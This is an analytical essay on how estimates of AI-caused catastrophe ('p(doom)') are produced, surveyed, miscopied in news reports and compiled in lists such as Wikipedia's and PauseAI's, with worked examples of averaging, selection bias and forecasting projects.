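A new answer format would not change a settled opinion about the odds this much. Most of these people probably had only a feeling that extinction was unlikely, and gave whatever number seemed to mean "unlikely" on each form.

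Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described a further test in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The institute removed the least likely examples from its list and asked again, and several people chose the lowest probability that remained. Karger thinks they may have been bad at judging small probabilities, or may only have been trying to say that the risk was very low.

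The lower answers aren't more believable just because they look more precise. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs has roughly a one in 1.3 million chance of hitting Earth by 2100. Unless fewer than one in ten such asteroids would kill everybody, one in 15 million is too low for extinction from all causes, even if AI, nuclear war and pandemics add no risk.

The experiment also changed both the format and the examples at once. A better test would show one group rare events written as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and show another group only common events before asking for a 1-in-X answer.

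By September 2024 the institute hadn't tried the follow-up on superforecasters or AI experts. Both groups have usually thought about the question before, so the format should affect them less. But even if it lowered their answers by a factor of only 100, a 5% median would become 0.05%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that the medians in the 2023 survey of AI researchers were similar across different wordings of the question, but those wordings didn't change the format of the answer.

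The public's answers also vary when everyone is asked for a percentage. When the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, the median answer was around 15%, but the most common was about 1%.

Some variation would remain even with identical questions, as Christiano has warned about his own answers. To measure how common this is, researchers would have to ask the same people twice. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) did this with 1,147 people and questions on various topics, but they also changed the answer format in between.

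### Do worked-out figures rest on anything better?

Some people show how they got their number. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, list four ways for humanity to survive. AI may never become powerful enough to destroy us because the science is too hard, or people may ban it first. If powerful AI does arrive, its goals may lead it to leave us alone, or people may be able to detect and disable any system that wants to destroy us. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the three philosophers multiply the chances of failure. If each has a 50% chance of working when the ones before it have failed, p(doom) is:

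0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%

They show how much the answer depends on the inputs by inventing five people:

| Person | Science too hard | Ban | Harmless goals | Oversight | p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |
| Has most faith in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Has most faith in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
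| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |

Cappelen and his colleagues think the strong optimist is unreasonable and conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". Someone who is 80% sure that AI will never become powerful enough still has to be at least 75% sure of surviving if it does, or their p(doom) will be above 5%:

20% × 25% = 5%

This 5% covers a few thousand years. It includes extinction, near-extinction and futures in which people can no longer make meaningful choices about their lives, but not futures in which AI merely holds political power. It is therefore little help in judging whether Hubinger's figure for the next ten years is too high.

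Showing the steps has one clear advantage, which is that other people can find mistakes. The paper also considers someone who gives each of the four a 5–25% chance of working, and puts that person's p(doom) at roughly 24–81%. The bottom of the range should be 32%:

0.75⁴ ≈ 32%

Nobody could have caught an error like that in a bare number.

But the inputs are judgements, nearly all of them multiples of ten, and so is the choice of steps. The paper allows for adding "other survival stories", and a fifth one with a 50% chance of working would halve the moderate optimist's p(doom) to about 3%. Splitting up the question helps most when people know more about a part than about the whole. For example, there is a lot of evidence about how fast AI is improving, but hardly any about whether a worldwide ban could last for thousands of years. Bengio also worked out his 20% from several inputs, so it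 has the same weakness.

A figure can have two decimal places and still depend on a guess. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, an essay from 2026, multiplies probabilities for 11 claims and gets 42.22%. It then gives 60% of the weight to superforecasters, whose median for an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 0.88%:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% ≈ 17.42%

The essay describes the 60% weight as "largely arbitrary". A weight of 80% would have given about 9%, and a weight of 40% about 26%.

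A year earlier, the same writer's p(doom) was 3.38%. Most of the increase came from dropping adjustments that had cut the odds of doom by a factor of about 17. With those adjustments, the new figure would have been about 4%. The writer seems to be Liam Robins, a student who went through the same 11 claims on a podcast. He raised his p(doom) from 3% to 8% during the recording, according to Shapira's *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*. In the essay, the writer compares the new figure with 3.38%, not with the 8% Robins gave on air.

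Two people can start with the same inputs and report different figures because one gives the middle value and the other gives the average. If someone thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 30%, the middle value is 1% but the average is about 10%. Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that averages mislead when the inputs are this uncertain, and gives a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI. But if the person in the example were buying a ticket that pays $100 if the catastrophe happens, they should use the average and pay up to about $10.

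### The case against using these numbers in policy

The best-known critics of p(doom) are the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they say there are only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that none of them works for extinction by AI.

One way to estimate a probability is to count similar cases, as insurers do with car accidents. People have compared human extinction from AI to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Freitas-Groff (2023) tried several comparisons anyway, and got odds of extinction by 2070 that differed more than a thousandfold, from one in 10,000 to one in six, depending on the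 comparison.

People can also estimate a probability from a reliable theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and can use physics to work out how big an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has a theory like that for technological progress or politics.

A forecaster's record of being right is weak evidence that they can judge very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the exact probability of every event, one of whom never gives a figure below 1%. Telling them apart would take around 100 million forecasts with one common scoring method and around a trillion with the Brier score. Somebody with an excellent record could therefore rate a one-in-a-million risk at 1% without the error showing in their record.

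Those huge numbers partly reflect the mix of questions, since the imaginary forecasters mostly predict events that aren't rare. If someone gave 300 unrelated events a 1% chance each and none of them happened, we would already have good reason to think their numbers were too high:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

Karger suggests testing people on rare events with known odds, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges. This would show who can handle small probabilities, but it wouldn't test their understanding of AI.

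Narayanan and Kapoor call these estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers", and the 2022 tournament results support that description. The middle half of the AI experts gave between 0.25% and 12% for extinction by AI before 2100, while three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments restricting AI because of numbers that nobody can justify to the people the restrictions would burden. They don't object to such forecasts as research, and they think forecasts of AI's progress on specific tasks can be useful.

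Gold made a similar case against Hubinger's figure in September 2026. During the Covid pandemic, epidemiologists had earlier outbreaks for comparison and biological mechanisms they understood, and Gold says AI extinction has nothing comparable. He also complains that Hubinger and Coxon each have less than ten years of professional experience. This point is weaker, because even 40 years in the industry wouldn't give anyone a record of predicting extinction. He thinks people should explain how AI could go wrong and leave out the number.

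### What a rough number can still tell us

In *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), an episode of his podcast Doom Debates, Shapira replied that Narayanan and Kapoor had misunderstood the basics of Bayesian reasoning, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief. But Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that people can give probabilities for one-off events. They object to these particular estimates because they have too little support.

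Someone who describes the risk without giving a number is still guessing. Yudkowsky and LeCun could both truthfully say that the risk is "not zero", and a listener who heard only that wouldn't know they disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor use a rough number themselves when they say that Khan's 15% is about a thousand times too high to count as techno-optimism, which puts their limit for an optimist at about 0.015%.

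*AI as Normal Technology*, a later essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes AI as a tool that people can and should stay in control of, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. This is also a prediction about something unprecedented. Because the essay gives no number, readers can't tell whether the prediction is meant as likely or nearly certain.

Fischhoff, who helped to show that 50% can mean "I don't know", favours using numbers. In *Communicating Uncertainty*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he argues that people can learn how far to trust experts only if the experts say how confident they are and somebody later checks. In 2005 he and his colleagues asked experts for the probability that bird flu would start spreading efficiently between people within three years. The event was defined and had a deadline, so anyone could look up the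 answer in 2008. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) also argues that probabilities can be useful for policy, even for events like these. She works at Metaculus, a forecasting website, so she has an interest in people making forecasts.

When someone gives a rough figure of one in ten, we can rule out that they mean one in a million only if they would reject the lower figure when offered it. The institute's survey suggests that many members of the public wouldn't reject it. Hinton has said that even 1% is silly, so although his 10% may be a guess, we know he doesn't mean one in a million.

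Policymakers can also check whether the exact number matters. Karger recommends testing a decision at both 0.3% and 3%, and being much more cautious if the answer changes. Gowers says he doesn't know how worried to be, but he still thinks mathematicians should work on AI safety, because cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1% would save over eight million lives on average. Cutting it by only 0.001% would still save over 80,000 on average, so the case for a small research institute doesn't depend on getting the number right. A ban on advanced AI would cost far more, so the number matters more there. Englander, replying to Narayanan and Kapoor online, points out that if nobody can estimate the risk, the two critics can't be sure that restricting AI is unnecessary.

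### Which answers look improvised

| Answer | Does it look improvised? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Khan, 15% | yes | she gave a number only when the interviewer pressed her |
| Musk to Cruz, 20%, "maybe 10 per cent" | yes | he halved it within a sentence |
| Krakovna, about 20% | yes | she said it was off the top of her head |
| Hinton on Newsnight, 10% | partly | the interviewer supplied the number, but he ruled out 1% |
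| Bengio in 2023, about 20% | partly | he worked it out, but from rough inputs |
| Hubinger in 2026, above 10% | probably not | nobody had asked him for a number |
| Christiano in 2023, 46% | no | he published the parts, and they add up |
| Carlsmith in 2021, about 5% | no | he published six steps and defended each one |

Leike's 10–90% doesn't fit either description well, since he avoided making up a precise number by hardly giving one at all.

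Christiano's and Carlsmith's figures also changed, though they weren't improvised. When Carlsmith came to doubt his 5%, he could go back to his six steps and check what they implied. Musk has no such steps behind his 20%, so if he doubts it, he can only pick another number.

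## How reporting and list-making change the figures

Most people read a p(doom) in a headline or a compiled list, after a reporter has shortened the original answer and somebody else has copied the short version. Paul Christiano's "50%", for example, leaves out much of what he said.

On the Bankless podcast in April 2023, Christiano put the chance of doom shortly after human-level AI at about 50% and the chance of a deadly AI takeover at 10–20%. He published his breakdown of these figures on 27 April. Six days later, The Independent ran the headline "ChatGPT creator says there's 50% chance AI ends in 'doom'". The headline included only the first figure and didn't mention human-level AI. It also described Christiano as ChatGPT's creator, although he had left OpenAI before it released ChatGPT.

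Wikipedia's editors then used that article as their source for a table of well-known people's p(doom)s. A copy of Wikipedia's *P(doom)* page from 18 May 2025 lists Christiano's estimate as 50%, without qualification. Anyone who compared this with the 10–20% that Astral Codex Ten had reported in March 2023 would think his estimate had roughly tripled in two months.

By 5 December 2026, Christiano's entry in the table had a date, 3 May 2023, and a footnote citing his own post. But the footnote gives about 20% as his estimate for human extinction, when that figure was his estimate for the death of more than half of humanity. Christiano published new figures when he joined OpenAI's board, and an editor consulted the earlier post a month later, on 7 October 2026, but the table still has only the old figures.

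### Errors in news reports

Axios gave Hinton's 10–20% two different meanings within two weeks. On September 9, 2026, it reported the figure as the chance that AI causes human extinction. On September 23, Scribner reported it in Axios as the chance of societal collapse, which could leave billions of people alive. In October, Constantin described it as the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades. Hinton uses the number loosely, but none of his best-known answers is about societal collapse.

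Scribner also calls the estimate recent and links to Hinton's CNN interview of 12 August, in which he gave no new estimate. The headline of 字母榜's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, the Chinese column about Hinton's quarrel with Huang, similarly presents 10–20% as Hinton's reply to Huang. Hinton actually replied that he wasn't predicting anything.

Reports about Coxon and Hubinger contained more kinds of error because reporters could confuse both the speakers and their deadlines. Chen's (2026) headline, *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combines Hubinger's number with Coxon's name and deadline, though the summary below it distinguishes between the two men. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, attributes Hubinger's deadline to Coxon. 凤凰网, relaying a Business Insider report, attributes Hubinger's whole estimate to Coxon and calls Coxon a top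 safety researcher, though he worked on pretraining.

| Version | Speaker | Odds | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon's post | Coxon | "could" | around 2030 |
| Hubinger's reply | Hubinger | above 10% | September 2036 |
| Chen, headline | Coxon | 10% | 2030 |
| Leong, headline | Coxon | "could" | 2036 |
| 凤凰网 | Coxon | above 10% | ten years |
| Shendruk | Hubinger | above 10% | 2030 |

The 凤凰网 article later quotes Coxon's own words about the end of the decade, so he seems to have given two deadlines. Shendruk's change makes Hubinger look more worried than he said he was. If the risk is the same every year, a 10% chance by the end of 2030, a little over four years away, becomes this by September 2036:

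1 − 0.9^(10/4.3) ≈ 22%

Moving the deadline therefore roughly doubles his estimate, even though the number stays at 10%.

Yampolskiy's odds are also easy to miscopy because they contain so many nines. Axios gives them as 99.99%, which matches neither of the figures he is known for, perhaps because someone miscounted.

Lists sometimes attribute an interviewer's number to the guest. *P(doom) ranges from 10% to 99%*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists Sundar Pichai's estimate as about 10%. Wikipedia's table attributes that 10% to Lex Fridman, who was interviewing Pichai. The post also lists the philosopher William MacAskill at 10–20%, while Wikipedia lists him at 1–10%. Wikipedia's entry is undated, so a reader can't tell whether MacAskill changed his mind or somebody made a mistake.

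### Five versions of Wikipedia's table

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and other websites keep old copies of its articles. Eight people's figures changed across copies of the table from five dates.

| Person | 18 May 2025 | 16 June 2025 | August 2025 | March 2026 | 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | 20% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Musk | 10–20% | 10–30% | 10–30% | 10–30% | 10–20% |
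| Hinton | 10% to above 50% | above 50% | 10–20% and above 50% | 10–20% and above 50% | 10–20% and above 50% |
| Altman | not listed | above 50% | not listed | above 0% | above 0% |
| Karnofsky | not listed | 50% | 50% | 50% | 10–90% |
| Yampolskiy | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9–99.999999% | 99.9–99.999999% |
| Buterin | 10% | 10% | 10% | 12% | 12% |
| Mowshowitz | 60% | 60% | 60% | 70% | 70% |

Bengio seems to have become much more worried and then calmed down, but all five versions cite the same ABC News interview from July 2023. His answer was 20%. The 50% was one of his inputs, the chance of human-level AI within a decade, and an editor mistook it for the result. By Augenblick and Rabin's measure, these two edits add up to more movement than a reasonable person at 20% should expect over the whole path to the final answer:

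0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, compared with 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16

Someone who applied the test to Wikipedia's table could conclude that Bengio was overreacting to the news, even though he hadn't given a new figure.

Musk's 30% is harder to explain. All five versions cite the same Business Insider article, whose headline gives 20%, and none of his known answers since March 2024 is higher. The editors had removed the 30% by December 2026, but it had already spread. In September 2026, Shendruk printed a short table that gave Musk's estimate as 10–30%, and all five figures in the table match the March 2026 copy of *P(doom)*.

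Hinton's entry appeared in three versions in about three months, though he had said nothing new. In May 2025 it included a note that his figure covered 30 years and assumed AI would not be "strongly regulated". In June the editors removed the note and the lower figure, leaving only "above 50%". By August they had correctly separated his independent impression from his all-things-considered estimate in *P(doom)*.

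The June 2025 copy of *P(doom)* bases Altman's "above 50%" on his 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. It leaves out the part about companies and takes a joke literally. The later "above 0%" comes from his October 2025 interview with Döpfner and rules out only zero. The two figures therefore don't show that his view changed, though a reader who saw both might think he had lost nearly all his fear.

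Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, has the most misleading entry of the eight. In August 2022 he published a post about what might happen if companies very soon developed transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. He wrote that he didn't have much sympathy for anyone "highly confident" about whether AI would take over in that case, and he defined "highly confident" as putting the odds under 10% or over 90%. The table lists those limits as his own p(doom) of 10–90%.

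His own estimate could have been 15% or 70%, and it would apply only if transformative AI came very soon. Someone who gave that a 20% chance would get only 2–18 percentage points of overall risk from that scenario, plus whatever risk they saw in slower development. The footnote quotes his statement, so a careful reader can work this out, but in the table his entry looks the same as Jan Leike's 10–90%, which was Leike's own p(doom). The earlier entry of 50% had a citation to a 2024 Spectator article, and somebody may have arrived at that figure by taking the midpoint of 10% and 90%.

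Two entries that have since disappeared from the table weren't probabilities of catastrophe. In 2025 the table listed the computer scientist Richard Sutton at 0%. According to a footnote in the August copy, he doesn't consider human extinction necessarily bad, and someone with that view could expect extinction and still have a p(doom) of 0%. In March 2026 the table listed Roko Mijic, known for a thought experiment about a vengeful AI, at between −60% and −50%, although a probability can't be negative. He may have been joking or meant that AI makes other catastrophes less likely.

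### Wrong dates

Some time after March 2026, Wikipedia's editors added a column of dates to their list of estimates. This was a clear improvement, but some of the dates are wrong. Shane Legg's 5–50% comes from an interview he gave in May 2011, but it is dated 23 May 2025, when an editor consulted the interview. The entry for the investor Marc Andreessen has the same kind of error, with a date three months after the article it relies on.

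Dan Hendrycks's "above 80%" is dated 7 December 2023, but older copies of the list cite a Fast Company article from 12 July 2023 as its source. Somebody seems to have swapped the day and the month, turning 07-12 into 12-07. The entry for the software engineer Grady Booch has the same source and the same wrong date, while Leike's entry, also from that article, has the right one. Hendrycks therefore probably gave his figure by July, not in December, the date given above.

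Wikipedia lists only one estimate for the philosopher Toby Ord, 10%, and dates it to a 2023 news article. AI Impacts traces that figure to his 2020 book, *The Precipice*, where it was the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120. AI Impacts also lists a figure of 20%, which assumes that people create something more intelligent than themselves this century. Someone who had seen only the Wikipedia figure and then heard Ord say 20% might wrongly think he had doubled his estimate.

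Dario Amodei's entry combines two interviews. It gives his range of 10–25% from October 2023 but dates it September 2025, when he said 25%. ControlAI, a campaign group, lists the two statements separately in its collection of quotations, *AI Industry Leaders*, with the wording and month of each.

The December 2026 table has 39 entries. Nine have no date, and only four give a time horizon for the person's estimate, always in a footnote.

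### PauseAI's list

PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* once gave more detail about what its figures meant than it does now. An early version, from some time after November 2023, describes Hinton's figure as the chance of extinction in the next 30 years if AI is unregulated. In the next version, PauseAI changed this to the chance of wiping out humanity in the next 20 years and dropped the condition about regulation. By November 2024, PauseAI had replaced the event and time frame with a note that he had recently said "Kinda 50-50" on good outcomes and had earlier mentioned 10%.

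The list ranks people by their odds, and the new note moved Hinton from near Buterin's 10% to just below Scott Alexander's 33%, about where a range of 10–50% would go. But the 50% was his estimate of the chance of a good outcome. *The Economics of p(doom)*, which took its expert estimates from PauseAI, puts Hinton's p(doom) at about 50%. That number may have come from this note and not from his remark to METR, in which case the paper used his odds of a good outcome as his odds of doom.

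Christiano's position on the list also changed, because the compilers switched which of his two answers they used to rank him. They already had both. The early version placed him between Khan's 15% and Amodei's 10–25%, with a note that the risk would reach 50% with human-level AI. By November 2024, the compilers had removed the note and listed him beside Karnofsky, at about 50%. They had also removed a note that Buterin's figure referred specifically to AI takeover.

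PauseAI does warn that people use different definitions and often leave out the time horizon. But by May 2026, PauseAI had added everyday dangers to the ranking, which makes the numbers look more comparable than they are. One of these is Russian roulette with ten pulls of the trigger, which it ranks between Yudkowsky and Hendrycks. With one bullet in six chambers and a fresh spin each time, the chance of dying is:

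1 − (5/6)¹⁰ ≈ 84%

Hendrycks's "above 80%" comes with no definition of the outcome and no deadline, unlike the odds in Russian roulette, where everyone knows what losing means and the game ends within minutes. The same version still lists Khan as head of the Federal Trade Commission, though she had left by June 2025, so a reader might also take her 15% for a recent estimate.

### How the lists feed each other

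For LeCun's "below 0.01%", Wikipedia cites TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*, published in April 2024. The article describes him as one of the "three godfathers of AI", says he works at Meta, and mentions the asteroid. PauseAI's entry for him has the same three details in almost the same words, so TechRadar probably took the number from PauseAI. Readers who find the figure on both Wikipedia and PauseAI may think they have confirmed it, but both may rely on one person's attempt to put a number on a remark about asteroids.

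Yampolskiy's most famous figure also began with PauseAI. Yudkowsky had the highest estimate in the early version of its ranking. On 12 March 2024, Yampolskiy linked to the list on Twitter and wrote, "I am at 99.999999%". Later versions rank him above Yudkowsky. In April 2024, TechRadar put his number near the top of an article.

A list can keep the details readers need to interpret a figure. AI Impacts records the event, year and source for each estimate. Its 2019 entry for Christiano, for example, gives 0.1 as the expected fraction of the future's value lost because people fail to align AI, which is not a probability. Without that description, his p(doom) would seem to have risen from 10% in 2019 to 50% in 2023.

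### What the errors do

| Kind of error | Example | False impression |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong event | Wikipedia gives Bengio's odds of human-level AI as his p(doom) | he changed his mind twice |
| Lost or changed horizon | Shendruk changes Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030" | he is about twice as worried as he said |
| Lost assumption | The Independent leaves human-level AI out of Christiano's 50% | he contradicted his own 10–20% |
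| Wrong date | Wikipedia gives Legg's 2011 answer a 2025 date | he made a new estimate after ChatGPT |
| Wrong speaker | 凤凰网 credits Hubinger's estimate to Coxon | Coxon gave two deadlines |
| Stale figure | Wikipedia has none of Christiano's 2026 figures | he has said nothing new since 2023 |

The five copies of Wikipedia's table give a rough idea of how much apparent inconsistency comes from the way people's odds are recorded. Across the copies, the eight people's figures changed 11 times, not counting entries that appeared or disappeared. New statements by Altman, Buterin and Mowshowitz led to three of these changes. The other eight, including every change to Bengio's, Musk's and Hinton's figures, came from editors reinterpreting an old source, replacing it with another old one, or making or correcting a mistake.

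Five copies can't show every edit, and most entries didn't change. Editing also can't explain differences in people's own words, such as when Musk halved his estimate within a sentence while talking to Cruz, or when Hinton gave METR two figures.

Poor records can also hide a real change. Christiano's statements suggest that he became more worried during the autumn of 2026, but Wikipedia listed his estimate as 50% in both May 2025 and December 2026.

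## What a compiled list can and cannot show

If someone corrected every copying error in the numbers, dates and sources in Wikipedia's table, it would be a reliable record of what 39 people had said. It still wouldn't show what experts as a group think, whether they are becoming more worried, or which of them worries most.

### What an accurate list can show

A list is good evidence for any claim that a few examples can prove, such as the claim that serious concern about AI isn't confined to outsiders. Hinton and Bengio helped to invent the technology, Amodei runs one of the leading companies, and all three have put the odds of catastrophe at 10% or more. These three examples are enough to prove the claim, however the compiler chose them.

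An accurate list can also show that informed people disagree widely. LeCun and Yudkowsky have both thought about AI for decades, and no change of definition or deadline would bring their answers close together.

People often try to prove more than a compiled list can show. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, there is a "broad consensus in the field" that misaligned AI poses a significant threat of catastrophe. The proposal quotes Bengio's estimate of 20% and Amodei's of 10–25%. Both quotations are accurate, but two people's estimates don't establish a consensus.

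The proposal also cites a survey, which is better evidence. In it, 38% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform people at every task, and the other 62% gave less than 10%. Some of that 62% may still consider a 5% risk significant, but a list of famous names can't show whether they do.

### Who gets onto a list

Compilers collect numbers that people have already given in public, so they mostly find people who are famous, outspoken or happy to put a figure on the risk. A pollster instead tries to choose people who represent a larger group.

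In November 2026, the safety researcher Nikola Jurkovic published a warning about AI on X, addressed to "my loved ones". The headline of Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) has everything a compiler needs for a new entry. Other researchers wrote nothing that month, perhaps because they weren't worried, so compilers had no new entries to add for them.

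A compiled list also leaves out prominent people who decline to give a number. Hassabis's opinion matters as much as Amodei's, but his answer, "non-zero", doesn't fit in a column of percentages. Shendruk does list Altman, at ">0%", which can't be averaged with the other figures. Sometimes a reporter uses a verbal description even though a number exists. The summary of Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI but omits the 4% and 15% he had published the day before.

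These gaps matter more because people's willingness to give a number is probably related to how worried they are. Field (2025) surveyed AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about safety may make people worry, or worried people may choose to learn about it. Either way, experts who have a p(doom) ready are likely to be more worried than their colleagues.

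The effect on an average can be large. Imagine 1,000 experts, of whom 100 would say 40% and the other 900 would say 2%. Their average is:

0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 2% = 5.8%

Now imagine that one in five of the worried experts gives a number in public, but only one in 50 of the others does. A perfect list would contain 20 worried experts and 18 of the rest, with an average of:

(20 × 40% + 18 × 2%) ÷ 38 = 22%

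The list's average is nearly four times too high, even though everyone was honest and the compiler made no mistakes. We can't correct a real list in the same way, because nobody knows how much more likely worried experts are to speak up than other experts.

The people on a list also influence one another. Musk's 10–20% seems to come from Hinton, for example, and Hinton's partly from his acquaintances. Averaging many estimates works because individual mistakes partly cancel out, but mistakes that people share don't cancel. If *n* people make errors of similar size, and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*, their average is only as reliable as the average of this many independent estimates:

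*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

For the 39 people in Wikipedia's table, with an invented correlation of 0.5, that comes to:

39 ÷ (1 + 38 × 0.5) = 1.95

At that correlation, asking 39 people is about as informative as asking two who have never heard of each other.

### A rising average with no change of mind

Take a list of five people who say 2%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 18%. Their average is 10%. A sixth person, who has believed for years that the risk is 50%, then gives an interview, and the compiler adds the figure:

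(2% + 5% + 10% + 15% + 18% + 50%) ÷ 6 ≈ 16.7%

A reporter who compared the two versions could write that experts' fear of AI had risen by two thirds, even though nobody had changed their mind. The median is less affected, but it still rises from 10% to 12.5%.

The average can even rise while people are growing calmer. If the original five had each cut their estimate by a fifth before the sixth person joined, their figures would add up to 40%, and the new average would be:

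(40% + 50%) ÷ 6 = 15%

To find a trend, a compiler would have to follow the same people and ask them the same question each time. Most lists instead keep one figure per person, taken from that person's last memorable statement, whatever the year. An average of Legg's answer from 2011, Christiano's from 2023 and Jurkovic's from 2026 doesn't describe opinion in any of those years.

Ranking the figures doesn't show who is most worried, because people were estimating different things. A list sorted by probability puts Amodei, at 10–25%, above Hubinger, at "above 10%". But Hubinger's estimate is for a much narrower event with a deadline, so he could easily be the more worried of the two.

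### Asking everyone the same question

Three projects of the Forecasting Research Institute avoid some of these problems by choosing the participants and asking them all the same question. The figures below are all median estimates of the probability of nearly the same event, a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than about 10% of humanity.

| Project | Who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
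|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Tournament, 2022 | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Automated AI Risk Outlook, September 2026 | four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 169 participants who made forecasts, debated them in teams and revised them. Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked for decades, so the organisers also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts and rewarded the best predictors. The institute and Rose Hadshar report that the best predictors were less worried about AI. Among superforecasters, the top fifth at this task gave a median of 0.088% for extinction by AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The best predictors may not have understood AI better, because superforecasters are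 a fairly small community who often discuss forecasts with each other, and they beat the experts only at predicting other superforecasters.

The tournament also shows how much the definition of doom matters, because the same people answered both questions. The superforecasters' median probability by 2100 was 2.13% for the death of a tenth of humanity and 0.38% for a world population below 5,000. The AI experts' medians were 12% and 3%.

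The tournament's experts weren't a random sample. About 42% of them, across all subjects, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long promoted work on AI risk. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out before the end. Those who spent months discussing existential risks may have taken them more seriously than those who left.

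The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a three-year series of surveys. Its experts come from a wider range of jobs. The 277 experts in *Wave 2* (2025) included 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. LEAP's ninth survey, described in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked about catastrophe.

The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave 12% for 2100, and LEAP's experts gave 5% four years later. These were different groups of people, so the drop doesn't show that experts became less worried. The comparison has the same flaw as the list that grew from five to six. LEAP could show a trend if the institute asks the same experts again.

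LEAP also reports forecasts that assume a given level of AI progress. The median expert gave a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2100 if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if by 2030 it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Estimates varied even more with the size of the harm. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, but only a 2% chance of a global catastrophe by the same year.

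Surveys can also be misreported. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to revise an early report because it had misdescribed a question asking people to predict other people's judgements.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), which Harford calls the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, uses AI models as forecasters. Every week, each model searches the web, reads sources, and submits its probabilities with a short explanation. Because the models don't get tired, the institute can ask about many sizes of harm, including events that kill 100,000 people or do $220 billion of damage.

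The Forecasting Research Institute's launch post, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), gives a 6% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, while Harford reports less than 5%. He may have used a later week's forecasts.

The published figure is the median of four AI models' forecasts. At launch, two of the models were from OpenAI and two were from Anthropic. They probably learned from much of the same text, including people's published p(doom)s, so their forecasts aren't independent. The institute also picks the models by their scores on an index of AI ability, so newer ones will replace them. This can move the median even if no model changes its forecast. For 2050, Opus 5 gave 1.5%, GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%, and the two in between averaged 6%, so the median was 6%. If a new model with a 7% forecast replaced Opus 5, the median would rise to at least 6.5%.

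### What a fixed question can't fix

Asking everyone the same question makes their answers comparable, but not necessarily accurate. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Superforecasters had given the results on four tests of AI progress an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds the same pattern in forecasts of the following 18 months, when both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more than experts.

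This gives little reason to prefer the experts' higher odds of catastrophe. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and a participant's accuracy had almost no correlation with how likely they thought a catastrophe was. Someone who correctly predicts how fast AI will improve can also still be wrong about whether it will kill people.

AI forecasters have a similar problem. They now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), but researchers don't yet know how quickly that success fades on other kinds of question. The question of whether AI will cause a global catastrophe is extremely different from the ordinary ones.

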